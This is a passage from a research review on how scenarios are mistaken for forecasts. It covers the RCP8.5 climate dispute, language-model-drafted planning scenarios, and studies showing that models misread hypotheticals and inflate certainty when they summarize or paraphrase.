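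That dispute was about whether RCP8.5 was likely, not whether it was meant as a forecast. Detlef van Vuuren, a leading developer of emissions scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario and it was always meant like that".

Mistaking RCP8.5 for a forecast exaggerates how much policy and cheaper clean energy have reduced expected warming. Hausfather and colleagues give 2.8°C of warming by 2100 for a new medium scenario based on current policies. That is about 0.7°C below the average of the no-policy scenarios, which was about 3.5°C, but 1.7°C below RCP8.5.

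In April 2026 van Vuuren and colleagues published seven new scenarios to replace the older sets. They judged that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's direct successor had become implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. On May 16 President Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC does not develop these scenarios and had not called any of them wrong, and that the scenarios were never predictions. Some newspapers also treated the scenarios as forecasts. *The Australian* described the change as scientists scrapping "apocalyptic forecasts". Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'*, reports that Trump said in December that a UN climate group had "debunked" and withdrawn earlier science. Yandell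 thinks he was most likely distorting the same update.

A year earlier, in May 2025, a White House executive order had described the scenario's status correctly. It criticized federal agencies for using RCP8.5 and cited scientists' warnings that presenting it as a likely outcome is misleading. Retiring a scenario means admitting a mistake only if the scenario was a forecast, so the 2026 claim depends on the reading that the order rejected.

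This history gives some support to putting probabilities on scenarios, since readers supplied their own likelihood when the authors gave none. But a stated probability might not have helped much, because many readers overlooked RCP8.5's position near the top of the range even though it was public from the start.

Specialists who know the difference between scenarios and forecasts also blur it. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) carefully separates predicting the future from exploring several possible ones, but also refers to the IPCC's "climate forecasting". The Oxford authors decline to predict anything, but later write, when discussing Rolls-Royce, that outlines of the scenario futures "have begun to become apparent".

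### Drafting scenarios with language models

Planners now use language models to research and write scenarios. An early guide, OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, gives seven prompts for doing this. The user describes an organization and its surroundings, and the model suggests possible disruptions and combines them into four stories with catchy names. The last prompt asks for a table that includes a three-sentence summary of each story. The guide doesn't measure the results of this procedure. It says the output may be adequate for informal discussion among colleagues who know that scenarios are "only and always fictional". But it also suggests summarizing the scenarios in a briefing note, which may reach people who don't know this.

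In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues describe a workshop they ran for ten managers at a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden. Two groups each chose a direction for seven trends in recycling, such as cheap or expensive energy. A facilitator put the choices into ChatGPT and asked for "a future scenario". One of the resulting stories begins, in translation, "In 2045, recycling has become a completely different process". The word "scenario" appears in the instruction but not in the story, so anyone who copies only the story omits that label.

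Six of the managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that creating a scenario gave them a sense of ownership and that ChatGPT had added value. They remembered their own scenarios slightly better than the others (average ratings of 3.8 and 3.4), though a gap that small means little with six people. The survey also asked which scenario best captured "the possible future". The paper reports that half the respondents thought their own scenario captured "the future in the most accurate way". This wording omits "possible", which makes the managers appear to have been judging predictions.

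Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe companies that used language models for real strategy work. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners asked a model to make workshop descriptions of 200 to 300 words "more captivating". At Unum, a British insurer, a model turned four scenarios into stories about life in the UK in 2040, which the team also made into three-minute videos. The authors, who include a manager from each company, estimate that using AI cut the time needed for these outputs by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. To check that the content was sound, Fazer asked outside experts to review its scenario descriptions, and Unum's staff went back to original sources. The authors also think the videos reduced the risk of misinterpretation, but they report no test of this.

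One of Unum's four stories described the "ghost scenario", the future that executives already take for granted in their strategy. This is close to an unstated forecast. The other three stories were meant to challenge it, but the model wrote all four as vivid accounts of 2040. Someone summarizing them later would need a note from the planners to know which one the executives had been expecting.

In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) come closest to testing scenarios against what later happened, but they use an automated planner, a program that searches for permitted sequences of events, instead of a language model. They described the world as it stood on January 1, 2021 and had the planner find every outcome it could reach within five events. For a group of six countries, the scenarios included wars between five of the fifteen possible pairs. Three of those wars had broken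 out by the start of 2026. For the Suez Canal, the scenarios included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

This measures whether a set of scenarios includes what later happened (its coverage), so the two wars that did not break out are not errors. But even this paper's wording is inconsistent. It introduces scenario planning as a way to prepare without forecasting, then says that its conflict study "aims to predict future geopolitical conflicts".

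None of these trials reports testing whether readers could tell that the finished stories were scenarios rather than forecasts. Testing this would mean giving the stories to people who had missed the workshop, or to another model, and asking what the company expects to happen.

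## Whether models understand hypothetical statements in short texts

Language models from 2023 often misread a single hypothetical sentence, even outside a long document. The clearest evidence comes from *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024). The paper tested models on one very short text and one question at a time, and checked whether they identified questions that the text didn't answer.

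They began with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for, and turned each answer into a one-sentence text. They then replaced the real names with invented ones. Finally, they rewrote each text in five ways that cancel its claim and left the question unchanged. The table adapts their examples.

| Form | Text | What did the Zogloxians fight for? |
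|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | Women's rights |
| Negation | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. | None |
| "Unlikely" | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | None |
| Modal verb | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. | None |
| If-clause | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, their society might have become more equal. | None |
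| Would-clause | If their society had been progressive, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. | None |

The models had to copy the shortest stretch of text that answered the question, or return "None" if there was no answer. Basmov and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, along with GPT-4, Mixtral 8x7B and the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.)

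Every model was nearly perfect on the affirmative texts, and all but Mixtral did well with "did not". Most did worse with "unlikely", especially LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. Scores fell much further for every model with modal verbs and conditionals, especially with modal verbs. The researchers read through ChatGPT's errors on the rewritten texts and found that in 94.64% of them it had answered as if the canceling word or clause weren't there. For example, it answered "Women's rights" when asked about the would-clause text.

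The test may slightly exaggerate the problem. Asking for the shortest possible answer encourages a model to cut "might", and an answer that kept the word would still have counted as wrong. Models may also fail to abstain for reasons unrelated to hypotheticals. In *CoRE* (2025), six models judged whether described outcomes of short stories were true, false or unsure. Their F1 scores, which reflect both missed answers and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, were between 0.67 and 0.82 for "true" and "false", but at most 0.46 for "unsure". But "None" was also the right answer to Basmov and colleagues' negated texts, which the GPT models handled well, so a general failure to abstain can't explain why the same models did so much worse with "might" and "if".

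### Why the names had to be invented

Suppose a text says that Mary Wollstonecraft might have fought for women's rights, and a model asked what she fought for answers "women's rights". It may have overlooked "might", or it may have ignored the text and used its parametric knowledge (what it learned in training). If the text instead says that she might have fought for immigrants' rights and the model answers "None", it may have understood "might", or the conflict with its parametric knowledge may have stopped it from answering. The Zogloxians are invented, so a model has no parametric knowledge of them, and whether it answers questions about them correctly depends only on how it reads the sentence.

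Basmov and colleagues tested the hypothetical texts in three versions, with claims that matched the model's knowledge, contradicted it, or used invented names. On the modal and conditional texts, the models abstained least often when the claim matched what they knew. Most abstained more often when the claim contradicted their knowledge than when it used invented names. LLaMA 2 was the exception, because it tended to give the answer it remembered when the claim contradicted its knowledge.

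The researchers also read 2,880 responses to the true and contradicting texts. When models should have abstained, they ignored the canceling words in about 48% of their errors. On the contradicting texts, 22% of all errors were answers from memory, such as "Euro" when the text said only that the Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now. The researchers concluded that many correct abstentions on the contradicting texts were "right for the wrong reasons".

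The results on hypothetical statements also changed Basmov and colleagues' view of which models stick to a text. GPT-4 (with one of its two prompts), LLaMA 2 and Mixtral had all seemed to ignore their own knowledge when the statements were plain and affirmative, but that knowledge affected their answers when the statements were hypothetical. The researchers suggest that a model that misses the "if" compares the answer the text appears to give with what it already knows, then gives that answer if the two agree and usually abstains if they don't. They present this as a working hypothesis because they saw only the models' outputs.

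If the same thing happens with scenarios, a model is most likely to mistake one for fact when it fits the model's training data. It might well report a scenario of steadily cheaper solar power as fact, but handle one in which a major canal closes more carefully. A good score on tests with invented names wouldn't rule this out, because planning documents mostly concern real places and industries. Testers need to use both invented names, to check that a model can interpret the sentence at all, and real names, to check that it still does so when its training data covers the subject.

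Better prompts helped, but modal and conditional texts remained harder than affirmative and negated ones with every prompt. Most models scored higher when told to ignore their own knowledge. Most scored higher still when they were then asked whether the text contained evidence for their answer, and the answer was changed to "None" if they said no. Asking the models to think step by step helped some and hurt others.

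### What newer models do with "might", "probably" and "certain"

No known study repeats this experiment on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Newer studies test related skills, and the closest one tests certainty rather than modal status. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from words such as "might", "probably" and "must". For example, if Savir will probably be at a party, is it certain that Savir will be there? If Savir might be there, is it probable? The correct answer to both is no. A model that answers yes overstates the certainty given in the premise, which is the simplest form of certainty inflation.

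Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its "competence floor", the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. Random guessing gives 0.5, and only 9 of the 29 models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.46.

Those two scores depend heavily on questions that negate the conclusion, such as whether, if Savir might be at the party, it is *false* that Savir will probably be there. The benchmark counts "yes" as correct, but "no" is defensible because "might" leaves open whether something is probable. Opus 4.7 gave the expected answer to only 25% of the negated questions about faulty inferences. When the questions weren't negated, it correctly rejected 87% of the faulty inferences, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected 89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 65%, and the largest Gemma 4 model (31 billion parameters) 98%.

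The faulty inferences were of three kinds: from "might" to "probably", from "probably" to "certain", and from two separately probable events to their probably happening together. Opus 4.7 rejected almost all of the third kind, so nearly all of the 13% it got wrong must have been of the first two kinds, which overstate certainty.

Changing "Is it incorrect that...?" to "Is it not correct that...?", and "invalid" to "not valid", also lowered accuracy by more than 55 points for both Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. People find such questions ambiguous too, since "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. Anyone testing a model on scenarios should therefore ask each question in several plain forms.

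Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so their results describe quick answers. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) shows how much difference step-by-step reasoning can make. It uses pairs of logic problems with identical premises and conclusions but different rules about possible worlds, chosen so that the conclusion follows in only one of them. For example, "traffic doubles" follows from "necessarily, traffic doubles" only if the actual world is one of the worlds that "necessarily" covers. A model that ignores this rule makes the same mistake as someone who treats a claim about every future in which the canal closes as a claim about the real future.

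When they had to answer directly, four of the five recent models did worse than a baseline that looked only at the stated rule. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 4.4% to 88.1% on the same prompts when its reasoning mode was switched on. This is only one model on formal problems, but it suggests that a model can be far more capable than its quick answers indicate. A planner who uses a fast mode to summarize a report may therefore get worse performance than the same model shows in a test with reasoning on.

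Recognizing a hypothetical is a different skill from reasoning correctly within it. *CounterBench* (2025) contains about 1,200 questions about what would have happened under formal rules of cause and effect, with nonsense names to prevent models from using prior knowledge. Most models did little better than guessing. A model could treat these questions as hypothetical and still answer them incorrectly, so the result provides little evidence about whether models mistake scenarios for forecasts.

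### Conditionals that imply more than they state

The 2026 evidence on ordinary "if" sentences is more encouraging. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary has said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and the lawn has not been mowed. When asked whether Paul got the money, people said no in more than 88% of such cases, because they took Mary to mean "only if".

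Many models did far worse by this standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer 11% of the time. But Mary never said that Paul couldn't earn €50 in some other way, so the expected answer doesn't follow logically from her words. Morosi and colleagues found that twelve models, including GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, stuck closely to the logical meaning of "if" and missed what people usually infer from it. Eight others read every conditional as "only if". In the control items, where the context settled the answer, the models as a group did about as well as people.

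In a planning document, reading "if" literally is often better than reading it as "only if". The port's planners gave traffic a 0.1 chance of doubling even if the canal stays open, so a reader would be wrong to take "If the canal closes, traffic will double" to mean that traffic will double only if the canal closes.

Morosi and colleagues also used sentences such as "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. People concluded this 57% of the time, and the models rarely did. The port report could contain a similar sentence, such as "If the board wants more space, there is land for sale to the east." Summarizing this as "the land is for sale only if the board wants more space" would be over-hedging.

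A conditional can also convey a fact without stating it. Most people who hear "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" conclude that Theo has a wife, whether or not he hates sonnets. Linguists call such background assumptions presuppositions. In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) built about 8,500 sentence pairs to test whether models draw the same kind of conclusion. They tested four small models: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, and versions of Llama and Gemma with about a billion parameters.

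Without further training on the task, RoBERTa and DeBERTa gave the same answer as people on every original pair. The researchers then changed the sentences so that the conclusion no longer followed. "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit" gives no reason to think that Matt owns a wetsuit, but the models often inferred that he does. They were correct on only 24% to 52% of the altered pairs. They seem to have learned that a phrase in a certain position signals a fact, regardless of what the phrase says. Larger models may not share this weakness, but the result shows that a model can score 100% on a test by using a rule that fails on other sentences.

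### Unfinished events and ambiguous modals

"The athletes were running" implies that they ran, but "The carpenter was building a gazebo" doesn't imply that the carpenter finished it. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) tested this difference with 100 verbs of each kind. Neither sentence is hypothetical, but assuming that the gazebo was finished is similar to mistaking a scenario for a forecast, because in both cases the model reports an outcome that the text leaves open.

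Seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters labeled conclusions as true, false or unknown. Six marked conclusions such as "The carpenter built a gazebo" as true at least 94% of the time, and the seventh, Qwen2.5, did so 53% of the time. Even when the text added that something had stopped the work, such as a storm wrecking the frame, the models labeled the event complete in 46% to 75% of cases.

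Size made a large difference within the Qwen2.5 family. The model with 1.5 billion parameters treated every unfinished event as finished. The error rate was 53% at 7 billion parameters and 61% at 14 billion, then fell to 9% at 32 billion and 16% at 72 billion. The two largest models still recognized more than 90% of the time that people who were running had run. These differences between sizes are a good reason not to apply results from small models to the leading ones.

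Prompting the small models to be careful often made them overcautious. When Ma and Miyao asked Llama 3.1 to list three ways an event might have been interrupted before answering, its accuracy on unfinished events rose from 2% to 97%, but its accuracy on running and similar activities fell from 98% to zero. Similarly, a model warned about hypotheticals could mistake the authority's real 2% forecast in the port report for just another possibility.

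Modal words are ambiguous in another way. "Ships may enter at night" can give permission or describe a possibility, and "must" can express an obligation or a conclusion. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, examined how seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters represent "may" and "must". For each meaning, they averaged a model's internal representations of the word across a set of examples. They then checked which average was closer to the word's representation in a new example.

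When a carefully written sentence of context came before the modal word, the three models trained on large amounts of text chose the right meaning at least 93% of the time overall. On recorded speech to children, the largest model's accuracy for "must" rose from 60% without context to 78% with up to five earlier utterances. Context helped small models trained on little text less consistently. So even fairly old models can use nearby sentences to interpret a modal word, though choosing between permission and possibility is easier than working out which of several scenarios a "will" belongs to.

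### From one sentence to fifty pages

A model that reads "might have fought" as "fought" in a short text will probably make the same mistake in a long report, which contains hundreds of similar sentences. But a report often repeats the signs that a passage is hypothetical, so a model that misses one "if" may still notice the chapter heading or the "would" in the next sentence. A model may also do better when it can write a full sentence than when it must copy the shortest possible answer.

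Success on short texts is weaker evidence, because in Basmov and colleagues' test the word or clause that cancels a claim is always in the same sentence as the claim. A model could get every question right by looking for "might", "if" and "would", but still fail on "Ships will queue for days outside the harbour", which contains none of them. To interpret that sentence correctly, the model would have to use modal subordination, carrying the canal's hypothetical closure forward from an earlier sentence.

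The questions are also simpler than a planner's, because the model only has to decide whether a text answers a question, while a planner reading the port report needs to know who expects what and under which assumption. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, tested part of this on FactBank, the news collection that records how committed each source is to each event. The best system on the author's commitments combined OpenAI's o1 with a separate program for finding events and reached an F1 of 78.9 out of 100. For commitments attributed to other people or organizations, the best score was 25.3, from a similar system that used DeepSeek R1.

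The models scored low mostly because they had trouble naming the right source and finding the right events. Of the 326 errors that Murzaku and Rambow counted, 53 involved the wrong degree of commitment. These included labeling an event as true or probable when the text left it open, as with the purchase in "Mary offered to buy an apple". Both models date from the winter of 2024–25, and newer ones may do much better. Still, this task resembles reading a planning report more closely than questions about isolated sentences do.

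A model that scores very well on single sentences can still make errors in a long document. If it reads each hypothetical statement correctly with probability 0.98, and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads 100 statements correctly is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and it would make two errors on average. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a model that keeps track of the label "Scenario B" may read the whole chapter correctly, while one that loses track of it may misread every claim that depends on the canal.

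## What happens to hedges and conditions in one rewrite or summary

A model can interpret a hedged sentence correctly and still lose the hedge when it rewrites the sentence. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on both tasks using clinical notes. When asked how certain the doctor was about a finding in a short passage, the model chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time. When it summarized whole notes, it kept the original level of certainty for only 46% of the findings it mentioned. The two tests used different samples, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a comprehension test can't replace a rewriting test.

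Most research on rewriting concerns hedges such as "may" and "suggests". Conditions such as "if the canal closes" turn up mainly in stray examples.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues asked models to reword texts, then compared how certain the two versions sounded. Their measure builds on δ, the difference in certainty between a rewrite and its source. They define certainty distortion (CD) as the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. For n pairs of texts,

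CD = (1/n) × Σ I(δᵢ ≠ 0),

where I equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Counting only pairs with δᵢ > 0 gives the rate of certainty inflation, and counting only those with δᵢ < 0 gives the rate of decreases. If a model rewrites ten sentences and makes three surer and one less sure, CD is 40%. A slight change counts as much as a large one.

Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The models were GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

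A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, then rated on a five-point scale which text in each pair sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and if it chose a different text each time, the researchers counted the pair as unchanged.

To check the judge, 129 people rated 240 of the pairs. They often disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's ratings correlated with the average opinion at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's, so the judge is a reasonable substitute for a human rater. In an earlier trial with 100 pairs designed to be equally certain, a version of the judge rated nine rewrites as more certain and four as less certain, so some of the reported distortion may be noise.

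### How often certainty changes, and in which direction

Distortion rates ranged from 12.5%, when GPT-5.4-nano simplified X-ray sentences, to 75.3%, when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote science news. Even plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model.

Many of these changes were small. Counting only the pairs that the judge labeled "clearly" different lowers the rate for news to between 4.3% and 15.6%. An older, smaller classifier also gave lower rates for the same news rewrites, between 29% and 42%.

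Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both science text and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 raised certainty about as often as they lowered it on science text. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it.

A hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than a firm one, which could by itself produce a shift toward certainty. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of very uncertain and very certain findings. All the models except GPT-5.4-nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the uncertain scientific findings but weakened only 20% to 50% of the certain ones.

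Larger models did not reliably do better. On news rewriting, the distortion rate was 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 74.8% for the smaller Haiku, but GPT-5.4's rate of 46.1% was slightly above GPT-5.4-nano's. The models also distorted certainty in different directions. GPT-5.4 stated 15% of the findings with more certainty and 31% with less, so it erred more toward over-hedging. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated 50% with more certainty and 20% with less. When the same three large models paraphrased X-ray sentences, all raised certainty more often than they lowered it. None of the studies in this section tested the leading models of late 2026.

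### When the lost word is "if"

A few of the example rewrites in Belem and colleagues' paper involve a condition or a hypothetical. In one, the original sentence began "If a birth is a positive life event" and suggested that happiness may be strongest when the event is new. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's paraphrase began "Considering birth as a positive life event" and stated that the happiness is strongest then. Changing "may" to "is" makes the claim more certain, and removing the if-clause turns an assumption into something the writer accepts. The judge gives one score for the whole sentence, which can't show how much each change contributed.

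Claude Haiku 4.5 changed "would have positive effects" to "significantly reduced" when it paraphrased a sentence about a vitamin D and exercise program. This turned a conclusion about what the program would do into a report of what it had done.

In another example, an X-ray report described a shadow on a lung that could be an artifact, but noted that "if real, this is new". A model's version for patients kept the doubt about whether the shadow was real but left out that it would be new. The judge recorded a slight drop in certainty, although the main loss was the conditional claim, which might affect whether a doctor orders another scan.

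One existing set of classifiers rates several aspects of certainty separately, including one called "condition". Belem and colleagues left the "condition" classifier out of their controlled tests because the set was less accurate on rare aspects, so their results can't show how often a rewrite drops a condition.

### Whole documents and repeated paraphrases

Belem and colleagues also had the models paraphrase or summarize 500 academic abstracts and paraphrase or simplify the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. Here the judge first matched each claim in the rewrite with its counterpart in the source. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims in the abstracts, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In the X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the matched claims.

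These lower rates don't show that models handle documents better than sentences. Half of the X-ray sentences in the first test were chosen because they expressed uncertainty, whereas most sentences in a full report are fairly certain. The document test also excludes claims that the rewrite omits, and the researchers haven't validated this version of the judge against human ratings. The documents were also short. Abstracts in the collection average about 250 words, so conditions are rarely far from the claims they govern.

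In another test, each model paraphrased a sentence and then kept paraphrasing its own output until it had produced five versions. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first version. For X-ray sentences, the errors accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share that became less certain barely changed for any model.

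Each change could be small enough that someone comparing only neighboring versions might accept it. In one chain, the wording went from fluid "could be" present around the lungs to "may be present" and then to a statement that it is present. The X-ray texts contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones, which may be why they continued to change, though the researchers didn't test this directly. Software that repeatedly condenses a model's notes creates a similar chain, but also shortens the text each time.

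### Findings that doctors only want to check for

Du and colleagues followed individual statements from source to rewrite. They collected 1,200 clinical documents, ranging from 17 to 4,013 words. A rule-based program searched these for phrases that express certainty or doubt and linked each phrase to the medical finding it described. This gave 9,184 pairs of phrases and findings, graded on five levels of certainty.

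| Level | What the writer conveys | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | The patient does not have it | No evidence of pneumonia | 3,233 |
| Probable present | More likely present than absent | Likely pneumonia | 2,147 |
| Possible present | One reasonable possibility | Cannot exclude pneumonia | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | The information doesn't settle it | Unclear whether this is pneumonia | 467 |
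| Non-asserted | Something to check for or monitor | Rule out pneumonia | 706 |

Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and found 82% of them correct.

Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) then wrote two versions of each document, a summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. Du and colleagues counted how many findings each version still mentioned, and how many of those kept their original level of certainty, became definite statements, became more certain but not definite, or became less certain.

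With a basic prompt, the models mentioned only 33% to 55% of the findings. Of these, 34% to 46% kept their level of certainty, 38% to 45% became definite statements, and about 2% or fewer became less certain. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, was between 82% and 85% for all these outputs, so a developer who relied on it would probably not have noticed the problem.

The true error rate may be lower. About a third of the pairs were of the "certain absent" kind, which contain no hedge to lose. Du and colleagues don't explain in detail how they identified the level in the rewritten text. If they searched for the same list of phrases, they would have counted "we did not find pneumonia" as having lost its marker, because "did not find" isn't on the list. The four outcomes also add up to only 84% to 93% of the findings mentioned, and Du and colleagues don't account for the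 rest. In Belem and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences it simplified for patients, though it worked on single sentences and had stricter instructions.

Of the five levels, non-asserted is the closest to a scenario. A doctor who writes "rule out pneumonia" mentions the disease without claiming that the patient has it or probably has it. In their classification test, Du and colleagues also apply this level to contingencies in a patient's future. But they report rewriting results only for the five levels combined. Non-asserted findings make up 7.7% of the pairs, so a model that mentioned them as often as the rest could get them all wrong and lose only about eight points overall.

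Only the classification test has separate results for non-asserted findings. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an F1 of 76.1 out of 100 on these when it classified findings one at a time, and 71.3 when it classified and ranked several together. Its scores for "certain absent" were about 95 in both settings. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, because "possible" and "could be" appear in the phrase lists for both the possible and the non-asserted levels.

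The five levels also form a single scale, with non-asserted at the most uncertain end. Changing "rule out pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia" in a summary therefore counts as a partial move toward certainty. The equivalent in the port report would be changing "The board should have a plan for a canal closure" to "The canal may close". Unlike the first sentence, the second makes a claim about the world, and the board might reasonably ask the planners for evidence. A certainty scale records this change in modal status as a small step.

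### From "was effective" to "is effective"

A summary can also lose the limits on a claim without losing a hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary's conclusion could be broader than the source's:

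- A statement about a whole category replaces one about a particular group, so that "the patients in this trial improved" becomes "patients improve".
- The present tense replaces the past, so that "was effective" becomes "is effective".
- A recommendation replaces a description, so that evidence in favor of a diet becomes advice to follow it.

These changes are more like dropping an assumption than losing "may" is. "Among the patients in this trial" limits a claim to certain people, much as "if the canal closes" limits one to certain futures. One trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described dulaglutide as an effective and safe treatment option for that group. The original conclusion contained no hedge, but Llama's version left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison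 with a placebo.

Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in a summary of an abstract as in the abstract itself, but the models differed greatly. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. Given a simple request to summarize them, Llama 3.3 included one in 89 summaries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31. None of the three Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also report that newer models tended to do worse, but the newest models they tested date from early 2025.

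Two coders classified the texts, and a third, who didn't know where the texts came from, agreed closely with them on a sample of 100. But the classification only records whether a text contains any broad conclusion, so it doesn't measure how many limits a summary has lost. It also counts some harmless changes, since people often report results in the present tense.

### How human writers compare

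People also make these mistakes. When Belem and colleagues applied their judge to real news reports of the same scientific findings, 23.9% differed in certainty from the source, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' news versions. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other goals and probably more information than one sentence.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarize medical research for other experts. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original articles in how often they contained a broad conclusion. The odds of containing one were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. Comparing models with these experts sets a high standard, because writers with a reason to promote research may be less careful.

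The press release for the study is an example of this. The first paragraph of Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether conclusions were broader than those in the source, and a broader conclusion can still be true. The 73% figure also comes from one model with one prompt.

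### Asking the model to be careful

The same prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, but most of them did worse with it. The table covers the four models from 2024 and 2025 that received all three prompts, and shows how many of their summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. The "step by step" prompt asked the model to take a deep breath and work through the task.

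| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this. Alternatively, the models may have applied "inaccuracies" only to wrong facts, as the prompt didn't identify a broader conclusion as an error.

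Du and colleagues gave models more specific instructions, telling them to use only information from the source and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. This raised the share of findings that kept their level by 7 to 19 percentage points, with larger gains in the summaries for clinicians than in the versions for patients. Even the highest share was only 62.5%. The prompt also asked models to stay close to the original meaning and level of detail, so it isn't clear which instruction made the difference.

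Belem and colleagues added their instructions one at a time. Telling the models to preserve the meaning and not to invent anything reduced distortion, but the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Telling them to preserve the degree of certainty removed most of this imbalance. With all three instructions, the distortion rate for paraphrases of scientific findings fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The share of paraphrases that raised certainty fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the share that lowered it fell only from about 24% to 21%.

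After this change, the errors in certainty nearly cancel out on average, but about two in five sentences still sound either more certain or less certain than their sources. Readers act on individual sentences, so a balanced average doesn't help them much if the sentence about queues sounds too certain and the one about fuel prices sounds too tentative.

Temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, doesn't offer an easy solution either. At zero, the model nearly always picks the likeliest token. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7, but Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at zero than with normal sampling in every model they tested. The two groups studied different models and faults, so neither result justifies a general rule.

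None of these prompts included an instruction to keep each claim with its assumption. An instruction to preserve certainty might not be enough, because a model can drop "In Scenario B" from a claim without changing how certain the claim sounds.

### Why certainty tends to rise

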